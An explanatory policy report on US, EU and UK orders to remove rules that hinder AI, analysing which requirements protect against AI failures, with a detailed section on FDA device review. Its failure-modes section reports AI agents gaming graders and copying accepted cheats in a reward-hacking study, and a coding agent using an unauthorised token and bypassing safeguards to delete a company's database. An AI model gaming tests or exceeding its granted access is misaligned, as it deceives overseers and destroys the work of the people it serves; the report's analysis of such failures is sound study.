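# Telling Protective Rules from Waste When Governments Remove Barriers to AI

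## Orders to remove rules that hinder AI

Hospitals, banks, airlines and public offices work under rules on how to test equipment, make decisions and keep records. Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules before today's artificial intelligence (AI) existed, but the rules still apply to it. A program that looks for tumours in scans is usually a medical device under the law, and an American lender that lets a program refuse a loan must still give the applicant a reason. Since 2025 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each looked for rules that slow AI down, with the aim of loosening them. An order or programme of this kind, called a removal mandate, tells agencies to review their rules, identify those that people say hinder AI, and repeal, waive or loosen them.

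A rule that slows AI may be protective friction, meaning that it prevents, limits or reveals a harmful failure by slowing or limiting the use of a system. It may also be waste, meaning that removing it would leave harm unchanged. Many rules are partly both, such as a useful test that comes with a form nobody reads. Both look like delay from the outside, and companies can describe delay when an agency asks them for complaints. The wording of a mandate therefore matters a good deal, because it determines whether anyone has to find out what a rule prevents before removing it.

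### Ten rules out for each new one

The American effort began with rules about AI itself. Three days after returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under President Biden's 2023 AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Trump had already revoked Biden's order.

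Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on 31 January 2025, covers rules on every subject, not just AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches Massive 10-to-1 Deregulation Initiative* (2025), an agency that issues a new rule, regulation or guidance document must name at least ten existing ones for repeal. For fiscal year 2025, the total added cost of new regulations, net of repeals, also had to be well below zero. For later years, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sets each agency's allowance for added cost, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule*.

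Both targets count documents and costs but not the harm that a rule prevents, although Executive Order 12866, from 1993, still requires agencies to weigh benefits against costs for their larger rules. An agency that needs room under its allowance gains most by repealing an expensive rule, and a rule that requires a demanding test is expensive whether or not the test catches any faults. A further order in February 2025 gave agencies 60 days to list regulations they considered unlawful or harmful. In *Executive Order aims to fight overregulation and unlawfulness in federal agencies*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, welcomed that list as a possible foundation for the ten-for-one policy.

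The general deregulation campaign was extended to AI in America's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the administration's strategy for leading the world in the technology. The plan had OMB work with all agencies, in line with Executive Order 14192, to identify, revise or repeal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also had the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025) points out that this request was the plan's first recommendation.

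### What the science office asked

The request came out on 26 September 2025, and people had until 27 October to answer. In OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the office wanted to hear about federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and administrative processes that "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment or adoption of AI. Its argument was that most federal rules rest on assumptions about systems that humans operate, and that five of these assumptions often do not suit AI:

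- A human being made the decision, and one can trace the reasons and the paperwork back to that person.
- Responsibility lies with human actors, or with a clearly identifiable point in an organisation where somebody decides.
- A human oversees the process, reviews it, steps in or supervises it continuously, because the rule prescribes as much.
- Rules on collecting, keeping, tracing and sharing data take no account of the scale at which AI systems use and reuse data in training.
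- Regulators test, approve and monitor products that stay the same after sale, or services that people deliver, and not systems that go on learning.

OSTP took its examples from two sectors. Medical device rules assume that updates arrive one at a time, which fits badly with a diagnostic tool that changes continuously, and vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. The five points are mostly fair descriptions, but they are not necessarily reasons to change a rule, because a requirement can rest on an outdated picture of who makes decisions and still be useful. A rule that demands a traceable reason does obstruct a system whose decisions nobody can trace, but it may also be the only thing that keeps the system away from decisions where its mistakes would go unnoticed. OSTP gave no figures for the delay caused by any of the five. That is reasonable in a document that asks for evidence,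 but the office had already concluded that frameworks built on these assumptions hinder AI.

It then sorted the barriers into five categories and, for most of them, named remedies.

| Category of barrier | What OSTP meant by it | Remedy it named |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A requirement built around humans, such as mandatory supervision, does not fit how AI works, though flexible application could often still meet its goal | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals, time-limited experiments |
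| Structural incompatibility | The legal concepts themselves presuppose a human, as when a statute calls for a human decision-maker | New legislation or a thorough rewriting of the regulation |
| Lack of clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but nobody has explained how to comply | Guidance, interpretive rules, sector standards, statements of enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that stops federal staff from using AI on work computers | None in particular |
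| Organisational factors | Staff lack the skills, the capacity or the willingness to use AI, or do not know what flexibility they already have | None in particular |

A reviewer can find the rules in the fourth category with a word search because they mention AI. Rules in the first two categories are harder to find because they are old, general requirements written without AI in mind. These are also the categories where a reviewer is most likely to remove a protection without noticing.

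In its notice, OSTP acknowledged that the benefits of AI cannot come "through complete de-regulation" and need policy frameworks, regulatory and otherwise, that safeguard the public interest. It reasoned that such frameworks build public trust, which leads to wider and faster adoption. The office was especially interested in rules that serve important purposes but contain requirements that AI cannot meet.

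The six questions do not fit this concession well. OSTP asked which AI activities federal rules hold back and what removing the barrier would make possible; which statutes and regulations are responsible, with citations; which waivers and similar tools agencies neglect; how to modify frameworks that are structurally incompatible with AI; what clarification would help; and whether organisational factors get in the way. It did not ask what a rule prevents, how often the rule has caught a fault, or what else would catch that fault if the rule were removed. Without that information, nobody can judge whether a rule hinders AI "unnecessarily", however large the hindrance is.

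The fourth question comes closest, since it asks for changes that would allow lawful deployment "while preserving regulatory objectives". That condition helps when a rule's objective is the protection at stake, but it does less for incidental protection, meaning protection against AI failures from a rule with another purpose. For example, someone could preserve the written objective of a record-keeping rule, such as efficient administration, and still drop the part that lets an investigator reconstruct what a program did.

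Anyone could respond, and respondents disagreed. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, wrote that legacy rules can inadvertently hold back innovation, while EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the premise that existing laws are a hindrance. Still, the format favours people burdened by a rule over those it protects. A company knows how long it waited for an approval, but a patient whom the approval process protected from a faulty device doesn't know about the protection.

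### What had come of it by December 2026

OSTP does not appear to have published a summary of the replies, a list of rules to change or a timetable. In the latest first-hand account, from January 2026, the office's director, Kratsios (2026), told a House subcommittee that his staff were working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of "undue regulatory burdens" and to write frameworks that protect the public interest, but he reported no findings. The White House site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists its AI orders and fact sheets, and in October 2026 none of them concerned the outcome of the request. A White House science report in July 2026 called again for fewer regulatory barriers, according to ANI's *White House Science Report* (2026). Meanwhile, individual agencies have acted on their own, as the health department did with its certification rules for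 health record software.

At the same January hearing, Kratsios defended regulation by sector, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said companies that build AI for medical diagnosis should stay under the Food and Drug Administration, and drone makers under the Federal Aviation Administration. So the agencies keep their jurisdiction, and the pressure falls on their requirements. The administration's campaign against state AI laws, which rests on an order of December 2025, is separate and does not affect federal rules on devices or aircraft. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a related proposal in Congress, would have OSTP run a programme of waivers from federal regulations for AI developers, Tech Policy Press reported.

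The White House's tone shifted a little in June 2026. In its *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump repeated that his administration would not stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation" but added that advanced systems bring new national security considerations.

On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order did not change the removal mandate. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, and that the new term uses the legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Reviewers now have to search for both terms,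 a problem that Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects for compliance staff generally. On 6 December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still used the old term. Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to propose new statutory wording. If Congress adopted a different definition, that could matter more than the new name, because it could change which systems a mandate about AI covers.

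### The European and British versions

The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. Its AI part would mainly have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, then due to start in August 2026, until supporting standards were ready, or until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Another part would have made it easier to rely on personal data for training. The Commission was mostly reopening recent laws about digital technology, whereas OSTP was also asking about old laws unrelated to it. The British approach is closer to OSTP's. In March 2025 the government promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation for business by a quarter within the Parliament, and that October it consulted on an "AI Growth Lab", where firms could test AI products under supervision while particular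 rules were temporarily relaxed.

### How each kind of rule comes off the books

In the United States, "rule" can refer to requirements with several legal forms. The form determines who can remove a requirement, how quickly, and whether they must give reasons.

Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, and an agency may waive a statutory requirement only where a statute gives it that power. This is why OSTP paired its "structural incompatibility" category with new legislation.

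A regulation is binding law that an agency makes under powers from Congress. To issue one, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and publishes a final version with its reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the same steps for a repeal, and courts check the agency's reasons. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), arose when the federal road safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency doubted that the automatic belts would do much good, since owners could detach them. The Supreme Court threw out the repeal, chiefly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The ruling comes close to creating a legal duty to ask whether part of a rule still protects people, but it applies only when an agency repeals a regulation and somebody sues. Agencies can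 skip the comment stage for "good cause", and in April 2025 Trump urged them to use that exception when repealing regulations that they judge unlawful.

An agency issues guidance to explain how it reads the law or what it expects of people. Guidance is not binding in the way a regulation is, and an agency can usually withdraw it without asking anyone. It can still contain important protections. For example, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency used guidance in 2011 to set out how banks should test their models.

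Enforcement discretion is the lightest instrument. The agency leaves the rule on the books but announces, or quietly decides, that it will not pursue certain violations. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally declined to review such decisions. The agency can reverse them quickly, so a company that relies on one takes a risk.

How easily a requirement can be removed therefore has little to do with how much protection it provides. Agencies given a deadline or a numerical target will tend to remove guidance first, because it is the quickest to withdraw. This can hinder AI, since the regulation that the guidance explained stays in force and companies have less idea of how to comply, which is OSTP's third category of barrier. Read literally, the ten-for-one order also requires an agency to identify ten documents for repeal when it issues the new guidance that OSTP recommends as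 a remedy, unless OMB counts that guidance as deregulation.

### Friction, red tape and sludge

Friction is a neutral term for anything that makes a task slower or more laborious. Barry Bozeman, who studies public administration, defines red tape in *Bureaucracy and Red Tape* (2000) as rules and procedures that remain in force and impose a compliance burden but do not advance the legitimate purposes they were meant to serve. Some rules are red tape from the start, because the people who wrote them misunderstood the problem or required too much. Others start out as good rules and become red tape as circumstances change, which is the kind of case OSTP makes against the five assumptions.

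Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the regulatory review office inside OMB under President Obama, uses "sludge" to mean frictions that make it harder for people to get something they want, such as long forms, waiting times and compulsory interviews. In *Sludge* (2021), he recommends that institutions audit themselves for it. He also accepts that some sludge is useful, such as a waiting period that prevents a rash decision or a check that prevents fraud. Sunstein considers friction from the perspective of the person facing it. This suits a benefit claimant better than a company that wants to sell a diagnostic program, because the friction the company faces mostly protects other people.

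Bozeman's definition of red tape is stricter, and it leaves a gap for AI because it judges a rule by its original purpose. A requirement might have stopped serving that purpose years ago, and so count as red tape, but still catch errors in a kind of software that didn't exist when it was written. Waste is therefore the better test for a removal mandate, because it depends on how removing the requirement would affect harm, whatever its original purpose. It is also harder to apply. A reviewer can look up a rule's purpose in its preamble, but to work out what the rule now prevents, they have to trace how a particular system fails and where the requirement would interrupt that failure.

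## How a rule not written for AI can stop an AI failure

AI systems go wrong in a few recurring ways, which engineers call failure modes. A reviewer has to tell them apart, because a requirement that stops one often does nothing about another. For instance, testing a diagnostic program before purchase can show that it works badly at a particular hospital, but not that it will get worse next year.

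### The failure modes

Some AI systems work well on their developers' data but badly on unfamiliar cases. Many hospitals use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) contrasts two of these products. The Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it on hospital patients, whereas Sepsis Watch stayed accurate across several health systems.

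Drift is loss of accuracy over time as the world, the data or the system changes. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Of the veterans whom the score ranked in the riskiest tenth, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days at the start of the study and 14.3% four years later, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms. The formula had not changed. Most of the shift came with the pandemic, when the share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, that lower rate alone accounts for nearly all of the drop from 18.3% to 14.3%.

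Language models also invent sources and quotations. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report after an academic found that the report cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report. The academic could catch the errors because reports carry references that readers can look up, a convention much older than AI.

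A system can also game a test by earning a passing score without doing the work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 71 open problems to 100 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. After the agents had correctly solved 37, one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through the agents' shared library and the grader had marked the other 34 as solved.

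Automation bias is a failure of the people using a system, who accept its output without checking it. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a randomised trial found that physicians relied on a language model in their diagnoses even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, so these are not rates to expect in an ordinary clinic.

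Agents that can act on other systems add the risk of harmful actions happening too fast for a person to stop. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It ran into a login problem, found an access token meant for something else, and deleted the company's live database and its latest backups in nine seconds, according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

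Finally, the same error can repeat across many deployments. If every bank uses the same model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one bank will be rejected by the others too. Buying from different suppliers helps less than expected, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing one algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but their argument concerns the fair treatment of applicants and has less bearing on a technical fault that reaches hundreds of hospitals at once.

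### Cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also repeat because systems copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

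Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a file of code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

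To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

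In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When the warning accompanied an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning accompanied an accepted one.

The 94% and the network figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear how often this copying happens in ordinary use.

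### Five things a rule can do

A requirement can interrupt a failure in five ways, whatever its authors had in mind.

A rule can catch a fault before an AI system is used. Someone has to run the system on cases like those it will meet, compare its answers with the right ones, and have the power to block it. The strongest version is independent validation, in which competent people who did not build the system test it. Testing is unreliable when the test cases are unlike the real ones, and often the system has never been tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a review of 21 intensive-care studies, about three-quarters of which had no such test. A pass also shows only how the system performed at the time of the test, and *Validation is not enough* criticizes the way hospitals adopt clinical AI for this reason.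 A system can also score higher by gaming the test even though it is worse. Vaid proposes accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

A second function is to limit what the system can do. Someone identifies a dangerous action and sets up a mechanism to block it. The mechanism is a hard limit if neither the system nor its user can override it. Written instructions are not hard limits, and the explicit safety rules PocketOS had given its agent did not stop it. Limits fail when they are too wide or when there is a way around them, and both happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but the agent's token covered the whole account. The agent also bypassed Railway's website, which had safeguards against deletion, and sent its command straight to the programming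 interface, which had none.

Rules can also slow the spread of a system or its effects, or make it happen in stages. Railway's website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, and a hospital might switch on new software in one ward before the others. A delay helps only if someone notices the problem during it and can still reverse it. The delay also has to be longer than the fault takes to show, which could be years for a slow fault like drift.

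Some requirements expose the fault afterwards by making people keep an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what did what, protected against silent alteration, or at least the data needed to work out what happened. Kolla and colleagues could measure the drift in the veterans' score because the agency had kept both the inputs and the outcomes. But they published in 2025 about a decline that ended in 2021, so exposure can come too late for the people affected. Often the fault is never exposed. American and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor for drift without specifying how, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to do it.

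Finally, a rule can make a named person or company answerable. That party pays if things go wrong, so it has a reason to check the system or keep it out of risky work. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the cost of letting an agent act as the computing cost plus the expected liability, which is the probability of an error times the loss it would cause. If an action has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing the full value of a million-dollar contract, the expected liability is $100. That is probably far more than the computing cost, and it doesn't shrink as chips get cheaper. Herbosch (2026), a law professor, argues that documentation and clear accountability, anchored in existing law, can give the most safety with little harm to innovation. This is plausible, but Herbosch offers an argument rather than measurements.

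Answerability fails when the person who signs cannot properly check what they are signing. A signature from someone with automation bias provides little protection, and explanations from the software don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Answerability also fails when several parties can blame each other. PocketOS's founder blamed the makers of the agent and the hosting provider, while critics blamed the founder for giving the agent too much access.

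### Protection that came from human limits

A rule's wording can directly protect against AI failures its drafters did not anticipate. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a driver to keep "effective control" of a vehicle at all times (*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, 2026). Its drafters were thinking of human drivers, but the clause now also keeps driverless cars off the road, including any that would be safer than human drivers.

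Other protection comes from the people who apply a rule rather than from its text. Many rules cause little harm only because people are slow, their time costs money, and they hesitate before doing something that looks wrong. Suppose that a benefits office may stop a payment whenever a file shows an inconsistency. A clerk who gets through 40 files a day and errs in 2% of them makes about four wrong decisions a week, which the appeals staff can handle. A program that handles 40,000 files a day with an error rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the clerk's, makes 200 wrong decisions a day. The appeals staff can no longer keep up, even though the rule has not changed.

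Cost also limits law enforcement. Authorities have too few staff to detect every violation, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could find and penalise even the most minor ones. If a legislature had set a stiff fine expecting few people to pay it, automated enforcement would make the law much harsher than intended. Automation can also weaken a rule when the people subject to it use AI. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), large numbers of agents could learn to get around safeguards against market manipulation that regulators designed for human traders.

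Human reluctance is harder to measure. An official who gets an improper instruction may stall, ask for it in writing or refuse. Railway's interface had always deleted data immediately for anyone with a valid token, which was tolerable while the person typing the command knew why. Software sometimes shows this hesitation too, as Claude did in Vaid's experiments, but other models with the same instructions went ahead, so nobody can rely on it.

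Anthropic says that institutions rest on assumptions about "the sufficiency of oversight at human speed." A reviewer carrying out a removal mandate can therefore compare the old text with the new one and miss the loss of a protection that people used to supply. Sometimes the sensible response is to write that protection down, as Railway did when it extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

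### What the five assumptions may protect

Each of the five assumptions that OSTP called a poor fit for AI can serve at least one of these functions.

| Assumption | Function it may serve | Failure it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| People can trace a decision and its reasons to a human being | Expose the fault afterwards | A fabricated fact behind a decision, which someone can find and correct |
| Responsibility lies with a person or a clear point in an organisation | Make someone answerable | Careless use of an unreliable system, since somebody will pay for it |
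| A human supervises, reviews or steps in | Bound the system; slow its effects | Runaway action, if the agent has to wait for approval |
| Rules restrict how organisations collect, keep, trace and share data | Bound the system; expose the fault afterwards | Use of data from unfamiliar groups; an error that many systems inherited from one source |
| Regulators test and approve a product that then stays the same | Catch the fault before use; slow its spread | Poor accuracy on unfamiliar cases; an update that makes a system worse |

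Rules requiring human supervision are the least certain to stop an AI failure. A person who must approve each deletion can stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, because the decision is simple and comes up rarely. But someone who approves hundreds of scan results a day will probably start accepting the machine's results by default.

### One drifting alert, five functions

Suppose a hospital treats 500 cases of sepsis a year, and its alert flags 80% of them early. Then the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads lactate, one of the blood values the alert depends on, slightly lower than the old one did. The software is unchanged, but it now flags only 60% of cases early, so it misses 100 more patients a year.

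Testing the alert before purchase would not have caught this fault, which did not exist yet. Change control, the rules on which modifications need new testing or approval, would not have caught it either if it covered only changes to the software. A rule about laboratories might do better, since American laboratories must verify a new instrument's accuracy before they report patients' results from it. That check would reveal a large error, but a small one could fall within the laboratory's tolerance and still push patients below the alert's threshold.

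Bounding limits the damage if the alert can only add to ordinary care. Nurses who still check every patient every few hours will find many of the missed cases, though later. The hospital loses that protection if it cuts those checks because it trusts the alert.

The hospital had introduced the alert ward by ward, but it finished doing so long before the analyser arrived. Introducing the analyser in stages would help more. If the laboratory used it for only two wards in the first month, only patients on those wards would be at risk, and someone could compare them with patients on the other wards.

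Staff can find the fault by counting. In an average month the hospital has about 42 sepsis cases, of which the alert used to flag 33 and now flags 25. Chance typically moves that count by two or three, so a drop of eight stands out almost at once. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after sale, includes a demonstration in which a sepsis model fails if it flags less than 65% of true cases. This alert now flags about 60%, so it would fail. But staff can only do the count if the hospital stores the alert's scores for patients it did not flag. The hospital may keep those scores only because a record-keeping rule meant for billing or lawsuits requires it.

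Someone also has to do the counting, which is more likely if a named doctor is responsible for the alert. Otherwise, the supplier can blame the analyser, the laboratory can point to its verification report, and the nurses can say, correctly, that the screen showed no prompt to act.

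## Review before sale and control of updates in medical devices

OSTP's main example from medicine was the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a company may sell a device, and sometimes again when the company changes it. For most AI devices, this is the only time a public authority looks at the evidence before the software reaches patients. The review also takes companies time and money. Two attempts have been made in five years to exempt AI software from it, by the health department in January 2021 and by Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading scans, in October 2025. Both times the FDA had to explain what the review prevents, which agencies rarely do.

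### What the FDA checks

American law sorts medical devices into three classes, as FDA (2025) explained in its notice about the Harrison.ai request. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only meet general rules on matters like registration and manufacturing. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

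Most class II devices go through a lighter process called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company notifies the FDA and must wait until the agency finds the device "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology is different, the difference must raise no new kind of safety question, and the evidence must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most AI devices came through this process. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts radiology's share of the AI devices on the American market at 78%.

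Comparing a new device with an older one, called the predicate, saves a lot of work because companies don't have to prove again what earlier companies proved. But the reviewer asks whether the new device is as good as the predicate, not whether it helps patients. If nobody tested the predicate thoroughly, devices approved by comparison with it can also lack thorough testing.

Special controls partly make up for this. Until 2020, software that marks suspicious spots on scans was in class III. Ridley reported in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that an order moved some of it to class II, subject to special controls. These controls require several kinds of evidence, which address different kinds of failure.

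| What the company must supply | Failure it can stop | How the failure can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for important groups of patients and types of scan | Poor accuracy on unfamiliar cases | The buyer's patients or scanners differ from those in the test |
| A comparison of doctors' accuracy with and without the software | Software that misleads its users, including through automation bias | Doctors in a study may be more careful than on a busy shift |
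| A test method chosen in advance | Choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results | The company tuned the software on very similar images |
| A detailed description of the algorithm and its inputs | Hidden design faults | The reviewer reads about the software but does not use it |
| Labelling that states the intended patients, users and limits | Use on patients whom the company never tested | Users don't read it |

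FDA reviewers normally check the company's testing by reading its documents and do not run the software themselves. The review is therefore weaker than full independent validation, although the reviewers are competent outsiders who can block the sale.

### When a device changes

A company has to submit a new 510(k) if a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if the company makes a major change to what the device is for. The company decides this itself and records its reasons, which the FDA can inspect. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software, a security patch that does nothing else needs no submission, and neither does a fix that only returns the program to its cleared specification. Retraining is harder to justify without a submission, because a model trained on new images may answer differently on any scan. Many companies therefore keep a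 cleared model fixed, or "locked".

Controlling updates guards against changes that make a system worse, but it also delays repairs. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) pointed out that patients, scanning methods and ways of working keep changing, so a ban on controlled updates can raise clinical risk. A company that notices drift can either leave the old model in place or go back to the FDA.

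In December 2022, Congress offered a way around this by letting the FDA approve a range of future changes together with the device. The company describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans and has tested it on scanners from two manufacturers. In its plan, the company could commit to retraining the program on images from a third manufacturer's scanners and testing the new version on 600 scans from hospitals that supplied no training images. The company would release the new version only if the program still found at least 92% of bleeds on every make of scanner. If the program found 90% on one make, the company would have to keep the old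 version or send the FDA a new submission.

The plan removes a wait of perhaps several months for each update but keeps the test, with a pass mark that the FDA accepted before anyone knew the result. However, no outsider routinely checks the result, since the company grades its own test and the FDA sees the records only if it asks. Congress added one safeguard against gradual decline by allowing only the version the FDA originally reviewed to serve as another device's predicate, so a series of small updates cannot lower the standard for the next product.

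RSNA likes these plans but complains that they are voluntary and unevenly used. It wants the FDA to require them and to let radiologists report poor performance directly to the agency, because a radiology department often runs several companies' programs at once and no single company can see how they affect each other.

### The 2021 attempt to end the review

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA temporarily stopped enforcing the 510(k) requirement for many devices in short supply. In May 2020 a presidential order told agencies to consider making such relaxations permanent. On 15 January 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, proposed permanently exempting 83 types of class II device and one unclassified type from the requirement. According to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects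 Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021), these included AI software for triage, detection and diagnosis.

HHS made a serious argument about cost in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*. It cited a 2010 survey in which device companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to clearance, $24 million of it on work linked to the FDA, and waiting an average of ten months after filing. The survey probably overrepresented companies with novel products, as its researchers acknowledged, but HHS reasoned that even a tenth of the FDA-related cost would be $2.4 million per device. If the review gave patients nothing, that money was wasted. HHS added that established companies can have an interest in keeping a barrier they have already crossed.

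The result therefore depended on how HHS measured the benefit. It searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about device problems, for each type of device from November 2010 to November 2020. It then proposed exemptions for types with no reports at all and, it seems, for others with no reports of deaths. (The notice referred to a lack of "non-death-related" reports, apparently by mistake.) HHS conceded that the database could not show how often problems happen, because many go unreported and nobody verifies that the device was at fault.

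That concession should have been enough to stop the proposal. The FDA reviewed these devices before sale for nearly all of the ten years, so a low count might only have shown that the review worked. The few months without review were weak evidence too. Hogan Lovells' *HHS proposal to exempt medical devices from 510(k) process halted* points out that many of the sellers were new and that the agency had not told them specifically how to report problems. The record for AI was even shorter, since the FDA created the product type for AI diagnosis of breast images only in July 2017, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*.

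HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on 16 April 2021, under the Biden administration. In FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), they reported finding no evidence that HHS had consulted or even notified the FDA. They also objected that HHS had relied solely on the number of reports. The device industry had made the same criticism, according to MedTech Dive. The list of devices included a ventilator for use at home. Some devices on the list could contribute to wrong clinical decisions that never appear in such reports, according to a passage quoted in the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *HHS/FDA Withdrawing Device Exemptions Proposed by Trump Administration*.

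The law lets the FDA exempt a class II device only if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. Since 1998 the agency has generally judged this by four factors:

- The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks that come from its basic nature.
- The features that make it safe and effective are well established.
- If a change affected safety or effectiveness, users would readily notice it by looking or through routine tests before it did harm, or the change would add little risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
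- Changes to the device are unlikely to move it into a different class.

A count of reports bears on the history of risks and tells the agency almost nothing about the rest.

### Harrison.ai's petition

Anyone can ask the FDA to exempt a type of class II device, and if the agency does not answer within 180 days, the exemption takes effect automatically. *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* (Aguilar, 2026) describes this rule as a surprise even to its reporter, who had covered the agency for five years. Harrison.ai filed an exemption petition through the consultancy Rubrum Advising in October 2025, so the FDA had until mid-April 2026 to answer.

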